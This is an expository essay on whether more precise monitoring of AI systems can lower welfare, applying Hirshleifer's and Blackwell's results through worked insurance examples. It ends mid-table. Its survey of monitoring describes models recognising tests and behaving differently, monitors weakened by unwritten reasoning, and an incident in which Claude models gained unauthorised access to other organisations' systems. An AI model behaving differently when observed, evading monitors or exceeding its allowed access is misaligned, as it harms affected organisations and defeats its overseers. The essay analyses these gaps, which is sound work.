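# Can more precise monitoring of AI systems reduce welfare? Hirshleifer's paradox of information and irreversible deployment harms

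## What does more precise monitoring mean, and why is it usually expected to help?

Monitoring is any process that produces evidence about whether an AI system will cause harm or is already causing it. Most people who work on AI risk want more monitoring and want it to be more precise. But in 1971 the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed that news about who will suffer a loss can leave everyone worse off in expectation if it arrives before they have insured one another. It is not obvious whether this result applies to AI, where developers can withdraw a dangerous system but some harms are irreversible.

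Suppose a thousand small firms each hold $100,000 and all use the same AI agent, a program that pays invoices or edits records without a person approving every step. Everyone knows from experience that the agent will make a serious error at one firm in ten, and that the error will cost that firm $64,000, but nobody knows which firms will be affected. Then somebody builds a monitor that identifies those hundred firms in advance. They can stop using the agent, or the developer can repair it for them, and the other nine hundred can carry on. The usual view is that having the monitor can't make the thousand firms worse off, and a theorem supports that view.

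### Monitoring at the end of 2026

Evidence about harm from AI comes from tests before release, checks during use, incident reports and outside reviews, all of which have known gaps.

Before release, a developer puts a model through staged situations and records what it does. The model may recognise the test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently than it would in ordinary use. METR (2026), an independent group that evaluates AI systems, raised this problem in March when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low. Its main disagreement was about the sensitivity of Anthropic's alignment assessment, meaning the chance that the assessment would catch any bad behaviour, and it pointed to some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. METR added that it would have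 been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, so some of its confidence came from the deployment that a pre-release test is supposed to inform.

Checks during use include automated reviews after the event and classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous activity and can block it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers both for models used inside the company. Such checks can fail without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, highlights the company's disclosure of a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers. It also notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that models now score too well for the tests to distinguish more capable models from less capable ones.

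Many checks work by reading a model's outputs and written reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, expects these checks to catch fewer problems as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is therefore working on monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Anthropic already runs some of these in production, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the primary defence. Monitoring can therefore become less precise even at a company that is trying to improve it.

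Incident reports give some idea of how much a search can miss. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, after a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. The AI agent it used to find relevant transcripts had overlooked a set of them, which staff came across in August while assembling material for METR. That set contained the fourth case, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many. The first stage of this scan flagged 9.2 million for closer review, which found nothing else of similar severity. This is fairly strong evidence that there were no other such cases, though it depends on the first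 stage having flagged the right transcripts.

An outside review is limited by what the reviewers can see. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the risk for METR using only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. The internal report also included examples, omitted from the public version, that led them to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.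 METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much more non-public data, again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

A more basic problem is that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control, as Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Good scores on alignment benchmarks may show only that a model learned during training to do well on those benchmarks.

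None of this is nearly as precise as a list of a hundred firms. Most of the evidence concerns a model as a whole and is only loosely related to what will happen to a particular user. Monitoring could therefore improve a great deal, and it helps to define exactly what would count as an improvement.

### What makes one signal more precise than another

A signal is anything a person can observe that is correlated with a fact they do not know, such as a test result, an alarm or an auditor's opinion. One signal is more precise than another if somebody could produce the second by taking the first and adding noise unrelated to the unknown fact. Economists call the noisier signal a garbling of the other.

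Suppose a test correctly classifies 90 per cent of safe agents and 90 per cent of harmful ones. If each result is then reversed at random with a probability of one in four, the results are right 70 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7). The 70 per cent test is therefore a garbling of the 90 per cent test, and the 90 per cent test is more precise. *Notes on Blackwell Dominance* (Börgers, 2023) gives the general form. A test is a table P with a row for each possible state of the world, a column for each result, and the probability of that result in each cell. A test Q is a garbling of P if Q = PM, where M is a table that describes the noise, with non-negative entries and rows that each add up to one.

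Many pairs of monitors cannot be ranked by this standard. For example, one test might catch 90 per cent of harmful agents but raise a false alarm for 30 per cent of safe ones, while another catches only 60 per cent but raises a false alarm for just 2 per cent. Adding noise to the results of either test cannot reproduce the results of the other, so neither is more precise. Similarly, lowering a monitor's alarm threshold makes it more sensitive but not more precise, because it catches more harmful behaviour but also stops more harmless behaviour.

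### Blackwell's theorem

The statistician David Blackwell connected this idea of noise to the usefulness of a signal. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) compares two experiments by the losses a decision-maker can achieve with each. It proves that if one experiment is a noisy version of another, the decision-maker can achieve any result with the original that they can achieve with the noisy one. It proves the converse only for a world with two possible states. Sherman and Stein soon extended the converse to experiments with finitely many outcomes, and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) gave a new proof that doesn't require the number of outcomes to be finite.

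To state the theorem one needs a measure of what a signal is worth. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, writes it as the difference between the best expected payoff with the signal and the best without it:

V(σ) = E[ maxₐ E[u(a, θ) | s] ] − maxₐ E[u(a, θ)]

Here θ is the unknown state of the world, a is an action from a fixed list, u is the payoff from taking that action in that state, and s is the result the signal σ gives. Blackwell's theorem is that V(σ) ≥ V(σ′) for every payoff function and every set of prior beliefs if and only if σ′ is a garbling of σ. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls this a single objective criterion for when more information is unambiguously better.

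A person deciding alone cannot do worse with the 90 per cent test than with the 70 per cent test. Although they would not want to, they could always reverse the better test's results at random one time in four, which would reduce its accuracy to 70 per cent, and then act as they would have acted on the weaker test. Similarly, a free signal never has negative value to them, because they can ignore it.

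The gain can be calculated in a made-up case where a developer must decide whether to release an agent. Release earns $10 million if the agent is safe and costs $30 million if it is harmful, and we assume for now that the developer bears all of that loss. Withholding the agent earns nothing. The developer puts the chance of harm at 20 per cent. Without a test, release is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = $2 million on average, so the developer releases. With a test that is right with probability q, releasing only after a clear result is worth an average of 0.8 × q × 10 − 0.2 × (1 − q) × 30, or 14q − 6, in millions of dollars. This is more than $2 million when q is above 4/7, about 57 per cent.

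| Accuracy of the test | Best policy | Expected payoff ($m) | Value of the test ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Release whatever the result | 2.0 | 0 |
| 55% | Release whatever the result | 2.0 | 0 |
| 70% | Release only if clear | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| 90% | Release only if clear | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| 100% | Release only if clear | 8.0 | 6.0 |

As a test becomes more precise, its value stays at zero until it is strong enough to change the decision, then rises and never falls. Extra precision can be worth nothing even when a test is fairly good. In one of Liang's exercises, a person who gains only by matching an action to one of two equally likely states runs a 75 per cent test twice. The second run adds nothing. If it agrees with the first, the person makes the same choice as before, and if it disagrees, the odds are even again and neither action is better.

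The better of the two unranked tests described earlier depends on how much the same developer would lose from harm. If the loss is $30 million, the cautious test, which has few false alarms, has an expected payoff of $5.4 million, against $5.0 million for the sensitive test. If the loss is $60 million, the cautious test has an expected payoff of $3.0 million, against $4.4 million for the sensitive test. People who disagree about which of two monitors is better may just have different stakes. Blackwell's theorem ranks two monitors for everyone only when one is a noisy copy of the other.

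### Risk aversion and welfare before the news

The developer in this example cared only about average money. The thousand firms probably care about risk as well. Each has a one in ten chance of ending up with $36,000 and otherwise keeps its $100,000, so its expected wealth is $93,600. Most firms of that size would prefer $93,600 for certain to this gamble, which economists call risk aversion. They represent it with a utility function, in which each additional dollar adds a little less utility than the one before, and assume that people rank gambles by expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities.

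Suppose that utility is the square root of wealth in thousands of dollars. A firm that escapes has a utility of 10 and a firm that suffers the error has a utility of 6, so expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6. The gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure amount of wealth that gives the same utility, is $92,160, because 9.6² = 92.16. This is $1,440 less than expected wealth, and the difference is the cost of bearing the risk, on top of the average loss. Insurance is worth having because it removes this risk. Each firm would pay up to $7,840 for full cover, which costs an average of $6,400 a firm to provide.

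Ex ante welfare is expected utility judged before anyone knows what the signal will be. At that point all thousand firms are in the same position, so a single number serves for all of them. Once the monitor has picked out the hundred firms, nine hundred owners are relieved and a hundred are not, and there is no obvious way to weigh one group against the other. Drees and Eckwert (2007), in *Implications of More Precise Information for Technological Development and Welfare*, use ex ante welfare for the same reason. In their model, people invest effort in projects of unknown quality after everyone observes a public signal about each project. When everyone bears their own risk, a more precise signal never lowers the ex ante welfare of a generation at a given level of technology.

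We would expect this from Blackwell's theorem, because the payoff u in the formula can be the utility of a very risk-averse person. Risk aversion alone is no reason to turn down a free, more precise monitor.

The proof by imitation also requires that a person with a precise signal can still take the actions they would have taken with a noisy one. Specifically, each result of the precise signal must leave available every action that would have been available after any noisy result it could turn into. Blackwell's theorem ensures this by assuming that the options stay the same whatever anyone learns. A developer alone with a test meets the condition, because a test result does not take away the choice between releasing and withholding. The thousand firms may not meet it, because some of their options are offers from other people, such as full insurance for $6,400, and an insurer can read the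 monitor too.

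## What did Hirshleifer show about information and risk-sharing?

News that reaches everyone changes the terms on which people will trade, so the options that Blackwell's theorem takes as fixed may change. Hirshleifer (1971) worked out some of the consequences in *The Private and Social Value of Information*.

Hirshleifer's main subject was invention. Economists generally thought that private firms do too little research, because an inventor cannot capture the whole benefit of an idea that others can copy. Hirshleifer argued that people also have a reason to spend too much on finding things out, because whoever learns something first can profit at the expense of those who do not know it yet, even if the knowledge is of no use to society. The article has about a paragraph on what economists now call the Hirshleifer effect, the result that early public news can leave everyone worse off.

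Hirshleifer assumed that markets are perfect and cost nothing to use. Everyone knows what everyone else is willing to buy and sell, and at what price. People are unsure only about how much they themselves will own in the future and what their investments will yield.

### Foreknowledge and discovery

Foreknowledge is learning early what everyone will eventually see, such as tomorrow's weather. Discovery is finding something that would stay hidden if nobody looked for it, such as the properties of a material or the millionth digit of pi. AI monitoring produces both. Predicting which firms an agent's errors will hit is mostly foreknowledge, since the firms would eventually notice most of the errors. Using a test to uncover a dangerous ability no user has come across is discovery.

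Most of the article is about foreknowledge, which is simpler, but Hirshleifer argued that the same analysis applies to discovery. His example is an alloy with a melting point so high that it would make thermonuclear power extremely cheap. Whether such an alloy is possible is not a matter of chance. But someone deciding whether to invest in a business that depends on cheap power wants to know whether anyone will make the alloy in time, and can assign a probability to that just as they can to rain. The main difference is that even if the alloy is possible, nobody will know unless someone discovers it. The chance of learning that it is possible is therefore lower than the chance that it is possible, and hearing nothing is evidence that it is not.

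He also distinguished private information, which only one person has, from public information, which everyone has. News can arrive before or after people decide what to consume and invest, and it can settle a question or only shift the probabilities. His worked example uses news that settles the question and arrives before people decide.

### The corn example

The example has one good, corn, and two dates. Everyone has 100 units of corn now. Later, everyone will have 200 units if state a occurs and 80 if state b occurs, and they all believe the probabilities are 0.6 for a and 0.4 for b. Nobody can store corn or grow more of it, but people can eat it, trade it, and trade claims on future corn. An a-claim entitles its owner to one unit later if state a occurs and nothing otherwise, and a b-claim does the same for state b.

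People are risk-averse, with utility equal to the natural logarithm of the corn they eat, and they care equally about both dates. Expected utility is therefore

U = ln c₀ + 0.6 ln cₐ + 0.4 ln c_b

where c₀ is the corn a person eats now and cₐ and c_b are the amounts they will eat later in each state. If everyone eats what they own, this comes to ln 100 + 0.6 ln 200 + 0.4 ln 80 = 9.5370.

Since everyone is identical, nobody trades, and prices must leave each person content with what they have. With this utility function, the price of a claim in units of current corn is the probability of its state times 100, divided by the amount of corn each person will have in that state. An a-claim costs 0.6 × 100 / 200 = 0.3 and a b-claim costs 0.4 × 100 / 80 = 0.5. Each person's wealth is 100 + 0.3 × 200 + 0.5 × 80 = 200.

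Suppose one person learns privately that state a is coming. Their 80 b-claims will be worthless, but nobody else knows this, so the person can sell the claims for 40 units of current corn and buy 133.3 more a-claims. They will then eat 333.3 units later rather than 200. If they learn instead that state b is coming, they can sell their 200 a-claims for 60 units, buy 120 more b-claims and eat 200 units later rather than 80. Before they learn which state is coming, their expected utility is 10.2100. To do as well without the news, they would need 40 per cent more corn at both dates and in both states.

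They can do even better by speculating. When they learn that state a is coming, they spend their entire wealth of 200 on 666.7 a-claims at 0.3 each, and then publish the news. The price rises to 0.5, so the claims are now worth 333.3, and they sell half of them to buy corn to eat now. Their expected utility is 10.8830, which is equivalent to having 96 per cent more corn. The speculator gains from publishing only if they have already placed the bet. Hirshleifer thought that selling the information could be even more profitable, although it might be hard to convince buyers that it was genuine.

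If everyone learns the news at the same time, nobody can make these trades, because nobody will pay for claims that everyone knows are worthless. Prices adjust without changing anyone's consumption. If the news is that state a is coming, the price of an a-claim jumps to 0.5 and the price of a b-claim falls to zero. If state b is coming, the price of a b-claim jumps to 1.25 and the price of an a-claim falls to zero.

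| Who learns the state before trading | Utility if a occurs | Utility if b occurs | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 9.9035 | 8.9873 | 9.5370 |
| Everyone | 9.9035 | 8.9873 | 9.5370 |
| One person, who rearranges their own consumption | 10.4143 | 9.9035 | 10.2100 |
| One person, who also speculates | 10.9251 | 10.8198 | 10.8830 |

Hirshleifer concluded that this community should pay an outsider nothing to tell everyone which state is coming. The gains in the last two rows come entirely from other people, who bought worthless claims or sold valuable ones too cheaply. He compared spending on such information to mining gold for use as money, which uses up real resources even though a larger stock of money does nothing that a smaller one could not do.

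The example shows that public information is worth nothing to identical people who can only trade, not that it is harmful. The harvest is a common risk, meaning it affects everyone at once, so these people could not have insured one another against it, and the news did not destroy any insurance.

### When early news does harm

News about the state can do harm when people own different things and hear it before they have traded. Someone who owns a lot of a-claims gains if the announcement is state a but loses if it is state b, and cannot know beforehand which it will be. Hirshleifer calls this a distributive risk, which adds to the risk of a poor harvest. Risk-averse people would prefer to avoid it, so he concludes that a community of them "would actually pay something to a knowledgeable outsider not to reveal" the state before trading.

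The article gives no numbers for this case, but we can change the corn example to get some. Suppose half the people farm in a valley and half on a hill. A valley farmer will later have 300 units in state a but 20 in state b. A hill farmer will have 100 in state a and 140 in state b. Everyone still has 100 units now. The averages are still 200 in state a and 80 in state b, so the prices of claims are still 0.3 and 0.5 and each farmer's wealth is still 200.

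Without any news, a valley farmer sells 100 a-claims to a hill farmer for 30 units of current corn and spends them on 60 of the hill farmer's b-claims. Each then has 200 units in state a, 80 in state b, and an expected utility of 9.5370. They still bear the common risk of a poor harvest, but have eliminated the individual risk, the part that falls on one group and not the other.

Suppose everyone learns the state before trading. In state a, the hill farmers can offer only current corn for a-claims. At the new price of 0.5, a valley farmer has wealth of 250 and eats 125 units now and 250 later, while a hill farmer has wealth of 150 and eats 75 now and 150 later. In state b, a valley farmer eats 62.5 now and 50 later, while a hill farmer eats 137.5 now and 110 later.

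| | Valley farmer | Hill farmer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, trading without news | 9.5370 | 9.5370 |
| Utility if a is announced before trading | 10.3498 | 9.3281 |
| Utility if b is announced before trading | 8.0472 | 9.6241 |
| Expected utility, news before trading | 9.4287 | 9.4465 |

Both groups expect to lose from the announcement. A valley farmer's expected loss is equivalent to giving up about 5 per cent of their corn at both dates and in both states, and a hill farmer's is equivalent to giving up about 4 per cent. They lose because the announcement prevents them from sharing a risk they would all have liked to share, even though it destroys no corn.

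Hirshleifer then considers what happens when people trade before they hear the news. By the time it arrives, every farmer holds the same claims. Prices change, but nobody wants to trade again, and everyone eats what they had planned to eat. The news no longer does any harm, and its value is again zero.

Hirshleifer thought this second timing was the more reasonable assumption, and the harmful case therefore less typical. Trading and the production of information both go on continuously, so at any moment people will already have adjusted to what is publicly known. But this depends on people having been able to trade the risk. Firms that could not buy insurance against an AI agent's errors before a monitor was switched on are in the same position as the farmers who hear the news before they can trade, even if the firms had used the agent for years.

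He also thought another force, which leads people to produce too much public information, was probably more important. If people disagree about the probabilities, each may expect an announcement to prove them right and make their bets pay. In his example, a horse race costs $100 to run, and knowing which horse is fastest is worth only $5 to society. An owner who is sure of winning might expect to make $90 from betting, which is not enough to pay for the race. But several owners who are each sure of their own horse will be willing to share the cost. AI developers who each expect to come out best in a public safety comparison may be in a similar position.

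All of this concerns pure exchange, in which people cannot change what they produce in response to news. Hirshleifer noted that when they can, the gain from redirecting production must be weighed against the loss from distributive risk.

### Aren't the lucky ones better off?

One could object that the news doesn't make everyone worse off. When state a is announced before trading, the valley farmers eat 125 units now and 250 later, rather than the 100 and 200 they would have had after trading without news.

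The claim is about ex ante welfare, before any farmer knows whether they will be lucky. The valley farmers have a 60 per cent chance of gaining from the announcement, but they would still rather not have it. They gain about 0.45 units of utility if state a is announced and lose about 0.94 if state b is announced, so the probability-weighted gain (0.6 × 0.45, or about 0.27) is smaller than the probability-weighted loss (0.4 × 0.94, or about 0.38).

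We judge ordinary insurance in the same way. Most people who insure their houses never have a fire and would have been richer without the policy, but that does not make the policy a mistake. After the announcement, the farmers will disagree about whether it should have been made, since half of them have gained from it, so they can all agree only beforehand. Even then, agreement can break down if some of them already have a good idea of what the announcement will be. A valley farmer who is nearly certain that state a is coming would like everyone to hear the announcement before trading.

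People who reject ex ante welfare as the standard because they care more about how badly off the unluckiest end up should also oppose the early announcement in this example. Nobody eats less than 100 units now and 80 later if the farmers trade before the news, but valley farmers in state b eat only 62.5 now and 50 later if the news comes first.

A better reason for doubt is that the calculation needs a set of probabilities that everyone accepts. If the valley farmers thought state a was much more likely than the hill farmers did, both groups might look forward to the announcement, as the horse owners look forward to the race. It would then be much less clear what "everyone loses in expectation" means. People disagree widely about how likely serious harm from AI is, so the result is more convincing for frequent harms, such as errors in invoices, where past records can be used to estimate the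 probabilities.

### Drèze's priority and Schlee's theorem

In *The Value of Information with Heterogeneous Agents and Partially Revealing Prices*, Hatchondo (2005) credits Jacques Drèze, who published "Le paradoxe de l'information" in 1960, as the first to see that information could have negative value. According to Hatchondo, Hirshleifer formalised the argument in a general equilibrium model, in which prices adjust until supply equals demand.

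Hirshleifer seems to have realized fairly late that public information can do harm. *Notes on the Private and Social Value of Information*, a draft from March 1967, already has the corn example with the same numbers and concludes that public information is worth nothing under pure exchange. But its main text deals only with identical people and does not include the two timings.

Thirty years after the article, Schlee (2001), in *The Value of Information in Efficient Risk-Sharing Arrangements*, gave conditions under which better information makes everyone worse off. Hatchondo lists three situations in which this typically happens when people trade after receiving the information:

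- There is no aggregate risk, meaning that the total to be shared is the same in every state.
- Some of the people are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about averages.
- The economy behaves as if it had a representative agent, a single imaginary person who owns everything and whose demand equals the demand of the whole economy.

More exactly, nobody gains and at least some people lose, provided that the information changes what people consume. The result applies to any improvement in information, even if people already know something and remain uncertain afterwards. This makes it more useful than the corn example for thinking about monitors that are only gradually becoming more precise.

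The thousand firms that use the same AI agent fit the first description. Exactly a hundred of them will lose $64,000 each, so the total loss is always $6.4 million and only who bears it is uncertain. If the firms could only respond to the agent's errors by insuring against them, publishing a list of those hundred before the firms bought insurance would make every firm worse off ex ante.

If none of the conditions holds, news that comes before trading can help some people by changing the prices at which they buy and sell. But it cannot help everyone if markets are complete, meaning that people can trade claims on every state, and if people agree on the probabilities and start with no information. Trading without the news already leads to an arrangement in which nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off, and in pure exchange the news does not increase the total amount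 of goods.

Schlee also warned, based on the theorem, that the representative agent is indifferent to the information even though every person in the economy dislikes it. In the farmers' case, someone who owned all the corn would have an average of 100 units a head now and 200 or 80 later, whatever anyone announced. Their expected utility per head would be 9.5370 with or without the news, as in the original corn example, while the news lowers the valley and hill farmers' expected utility to 9.4287 and 9.4465. The representative agent correctly predicts prices, but its utility doesn't reflect any of the farmers' loss.

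Economists often use a representative agent because it makes a model much easier to solve. Schlee warned that such a model might seriously misstate the effects of better information in an economy with both production and risk-sharing, even if it performs well in other ways. Someone who assessed an AI monitor by its effect on an average firm could make the same mistake. The average loss per firm is $6,400 whether or not anyone knows which firms will have losses, so the calculation would include any errors prevented but not any insurance lost.

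The theorem covers only public signals. In Hatchondo's model, people receive private signals about a risky asset. Richer people mind risk less, so they can insure poorer people by buying the asset from them. Poorer people assume that many others are also poor and want to sell, so they take any given price as a sign that the asset is good and become reluctant to sell. Richer people make the opposite inference and become reluctant to buy. More signals bring the two groups' beliefs closer together and encourage trade.

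In his numerical example, everyone is best off when nobody has any information, worse off when everyone is fully informed, and worst off when each person has a single signal. But people would not choose to stay uninformed. If nobody else used the signal, a person who did would gain about 6 per cent in consumption, so everyone has a reason to obtain information that makes them collectively worse off.

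Other exceptions arise when people have not thought of every possibility. *The Value of Information in Risk-Sharing Environments with Unawareness* (2018) gives examples in which public information makes people aware of new possibilities and leaves some of them strictly better off at the expense of others. Denderski and Stoltenberg (2015), in *On Positive Value of Information in Risk Sharing*, argue that better public information can help countries insure against country-specific risks. Incomplete markets can also change the result. The Hirshleifer effect therefore does not always hold when people share risks.

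### Do people behave this way?

Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. Hatchondo cites a survey by Lerman and colleagues of people whose relatives had a hereditary form of breast and ovarian cancer. About 57 per cent declined a free genetic test, and one reason they gave was that they might lose their health insurance. He also cites a study by Banerjee and Seccia of trading in interest rate futures, which people can use to protect themselves against rate changes. Trading was unusually heavy on the day before scheduled Federal Reserve meetings, but not before two surprise rate cuts in January and April 2001. If some of the trading before scheduled meetings was for protection, the surprise cuts may have come before people who wanted protection could get it. Neither study measures a loss of welfare, and people may decline a genetic test because they do not want to know the result.

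*How is the Trade-off between Adverse Selection and Discrimination Risk Affected* (Bardey, De Donder and Mantilla, 2019) reports an experiment on whether people choose to take a genetic test. Far fewer people took the test when they had to show the results to insurers than when they could keep bad results to themselves. We would expect this if people see losing insurance as a drawback of being tested.

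In *EDGAR on the internet*, Bodoff, Levecq and Zhang (2006) studied which markets people prefer to trade in. The theory they tested predicts that traders who don't know whether they will be informed prefer a market where nobody is informed to one where everyone is, and like a market where half are informed least. Participants did prefer the market where nobody was informed to the one where everyone was, as Hirshleifer's argument implies. But they liked the half-informed market best, which contradicts the theory. They may have enjoyed the chance of an advantage over other traders.

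The most direct test is an experiment about banks by Cox, Davis and colleagues (2023), *Stress tests and information disclosure*. They wrote that they knew of no earlier experiment on the Hirshleifer effect, although one by Bodoff and colleagues comes close. They recruited 153 undergraduates at Virginia Commonwealth University. In each round, a student playing a bank owned an asset with a basic value of $6, $9 or $13, all equally likely, plus or minus a random amount of up to $5. The bank could sell the asset to one of three buyers or keep it. It earned a $15 bonus if it ended the round with at least $10, from either the sale or the asset itself.

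The researchers varied how much the buyers learned about the basic value. With full disclosure, buyers should pay only $9 for a $9 asset, so the bank would do better to keep it and hope for a bonus, which it has a 40 per cent chance of getting. With partial disclosure, buyers learn only whether the asset is worth $6 or is one of the better two. They should pay $11, the average of $9 and $13, for one of the better two, so banks with either can sell and be sure of the bonus. With no disclosure, buyers should pay only $9.33, the average of all three values. This is too low for a bonus, so the banks should not sell. The theory therefore predicts that banks will get the bonus most often under partial disclosure.

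| Share of rounds in which the bank got the bonus | No disclosure | Partial disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 43% | 70% | 50% |
| Automated buyers, bank knows the basic value | 36% | 58% | 44% |
| Automated buyers, bank does not know it | 33% | 62% | 34% |
| Human buyers, bank knows the basic value | 69% | 57% | 63% |
| Human buyers, bank does not know it | 69% | 64% | 62% |

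With automated buyers, which always bid the asset's expected value, moving from partial to full disclosure reduced the share of bonuses by 14 percentage points in one version and 28 in the other, even though the students often made poor decisions about when to sell. The predicted pattern disappeared with human buyers, who regularly paid more than the assets were worth, so banks often got the bonus under every rule. Cox and colleagues argue that overbidding is unlikely to be a regulator's main worry when banks are in danger of failing, and they put more weight on the automated sessions.

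That is reasonable, but only 29 of the 153 students took part in those sessions. The experiment also differs importantly from the corn economy, because its banks want to pool their assets due to the $10 threshold, and the theory assumes they are otherwise indifferent to risk. When the buyers were automated, no disclosure did at least as badly as full disclosure, so the best amount of information in this setting was somewhere in between.

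## How could a more precise monitor destroy insurance against AI harms?

Nobody appears to have published an application of Hirshleifer's result to AI monitoring, so this example is hypothetical. Two firms run the same AI agent. Each has wealth of 100, in thousands of dollars, and exactly one of them will lose 64 because of an error by the agent. Both are equally likely to be the victim, and neither can prevent the error. As before, utility is the square root of wealth, so the unharmed firm has a utility of 10 and the victim has a utility of 6.

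Without insurance, each firm has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8 and a certainty equivalent of 64. Its expected wealth is 68, so the risk costs it 4.

Without a monitor, the firms can remove this cost by agreeing that whichever one escapes harm will pay the other 32. The victim then has 36 + 32 = 68 and the other firm has 100 − 32 = 68, so each is sure of 68.

Now suppose a perfect public monitor identifies the victim before the firms have signed anything. The firm that will escape has no reason to sign, because the agreement would cost it 32 and give it nothing, and the victim has nothing to offer in return. An outside insurer who has seen the result would charge 64 for a policy that pays 64. One firm ends up with 100 and the other with 36. Before the monitor reports, each firm has an even chance of either outcome, so its expected utility is 8 and its certainty equivalent is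 64, the same as without insurance.

### What happens as the monitor becomes more accurate

Real monitors make mistakes, so suppose the monitor flags one firm as the victim and is right with probability q, which ranges from 0.5 (no better than a coin toss) to 1. Both firms see the result and then insure at fair odds, meaning the price of cover equals the average payout.

The named firm will lose 64 with probability q, so full cover costs it 64q and leaves it with 100 − 64q. The other firm will lose 64 with probability 1 − q, so full cover costs it 64(1 − q) and leaves it with 36 + 64q. The two firms can arrange this without an outside insurer. The other firm pays the named firm 64(1 − q) if the named firm suffers the loss, and the named firm pays the other 64q if it does not. When q is 0.75, the named firm receives 16 if it suffers the loss and pays 48 if it does not, so it has 52 either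 way and the other firm has 84.

The monitor is equally likely to name either firm, so each firm's expected utility before the report is

W(q) = ½√(100 − 64q) + ½√(36 + 64q)

Squaring this gives the certainty equivalent:

CE(q) = 34 + ½√((100 − 64q)(36 + 64q))

| Accuracy of the monitor (q) | Named firm ends with | Other firm ends with | Expected utility | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
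| 0.5 | 68 | 68 | 8.246 | 68.00 |
| 0.6 | 61.6 | 74.4 | 8.237 | 67.85 |
| 0.75 | 52 | 84 | 8.188 | 67.05 |
| 0.9 | 42.4 | 93.6 | 8.093 | 65.50 |
| 1 | 36 | 100 | 8.000 | 64.00 |

Each monitor in the table is more precise in Blackwell's sense than the one above it, because randomly reversing some of its results would produce the less accurate one. Every gain in precision therefore makes both firms worse off ex ante. The two firms have 136 between them in every row, so they lose only because the monitor widens the gap between what a firm will have if it is named and if it is not.

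In this example, most of the harm comes from the last improvements in accuracy. Raising accuracy from 0.5 to 0.75 lowers the certainty equivalent by 0.95, while raising it from 0.75 to 1 lowers it by another 3.05. This is because the gap in wealth grows in proportion to q − 0.5, but the cost of bearing a risk grows roughly with the square of its size. A crude monitor would therefore hardly affect insurance here.

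The damage could also be hard to see, because the number of insured firms would not fall until the monitor was perfect. With a 90 per cent monitor, both firms still buy full cover and still benefit from it. The named firm's certainty equivalent is 42.4 with cover, compared with 40.96 without it. But its premium has risen from 32 to 57.6, while the other firm's has fallen to 6.4. The firms can no longer insure against being named, because that has already happened by the time they can sign a contract.

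Little changes if the two firms bargain their way to odds that aren't fair. After a 75 per cent monitor has named a firm, that firm will accept any deal that leaves it with at least 49, its certainty equivalent if it stays uninsured, and the other firm will accept nothing below 81. They have 136 to divide, so the named firm gets between 49 and 55. Even if it always got 55, each firm's certainty equivalent before the report would be 67.37, which is still less than 68. Gottardi and Rahi (2012), in *Value of Information in Competitive Economies with Incomplete Markets*, describe a more general result by Campbell. For any way of sharing risk that people would still accept after receiving better information, there is another that they would accept with worse information and that, judged before any information arrives, is better for some of them and worse for none.

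The example uses an even chance of losing 64 to make the effect easy to see. For the thousand firms described earlier, one in ten of which will be a victim, a perfect public list costs each firm only 1.44. If the chance of being a victim is p and the pool is large, a perfect monitor costs each firm 16p(1 − p), which is about 0.16 when p is one in a hundred. As p falls from one half to one in a hundred, the expected loss from the agent's errors shrinks slightly faster than the monitor's cost, so that cost rises from about 12 per cent of the expected loss to about 25 per cent.

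### Why Blackwell's theorem does not apply

Blackwell's theorem compares signals for someone who has the same options whatever they learn. In *The Value of Information*, Sulganik and Zilcha (1996) study cases where the options depend on what the person learns, and give several examples. A manager who learns something about the firm's prospects may no longer be allowed to trade its shares, because many countries prohibit insider trading. Good news may persuade shareholders to let a manager take risks that they would otherwise forbid. News can also change prices and therefore what people can afford. Experts such as doctors and lawyers both estimate probabilities and influence which actions are possible.

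To allow for this, Sulganik and Zilcha replace the fixed list of actions with a list B(P, y), which depends on both the signal P and its result y. The expected payoff from having the signal is then

V*(P) = Σ_y Pr(y) × max over a in B(P, y) of E[u(a, θ) | y]

where Pr(y) is the probability of the result y. The only difference from Blackwell's case is that the best action now has to come from B(P, y). This is enough to break the theorem, because a person can no longer ignore the signal. Even if they pay no attention to a result, it has changed what they can do.

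One might expect more information to be safe as long as it comes with more options. Sulganik and Zilcha show that this is wrong with a small example, in which there are two equally likely states and four possible actions. The lists of actions are:

| | After result 1 | After result 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect signal | a₁ or a₂ | a₃ or a₄ |
| Useless signal | a₂ | a₄ |

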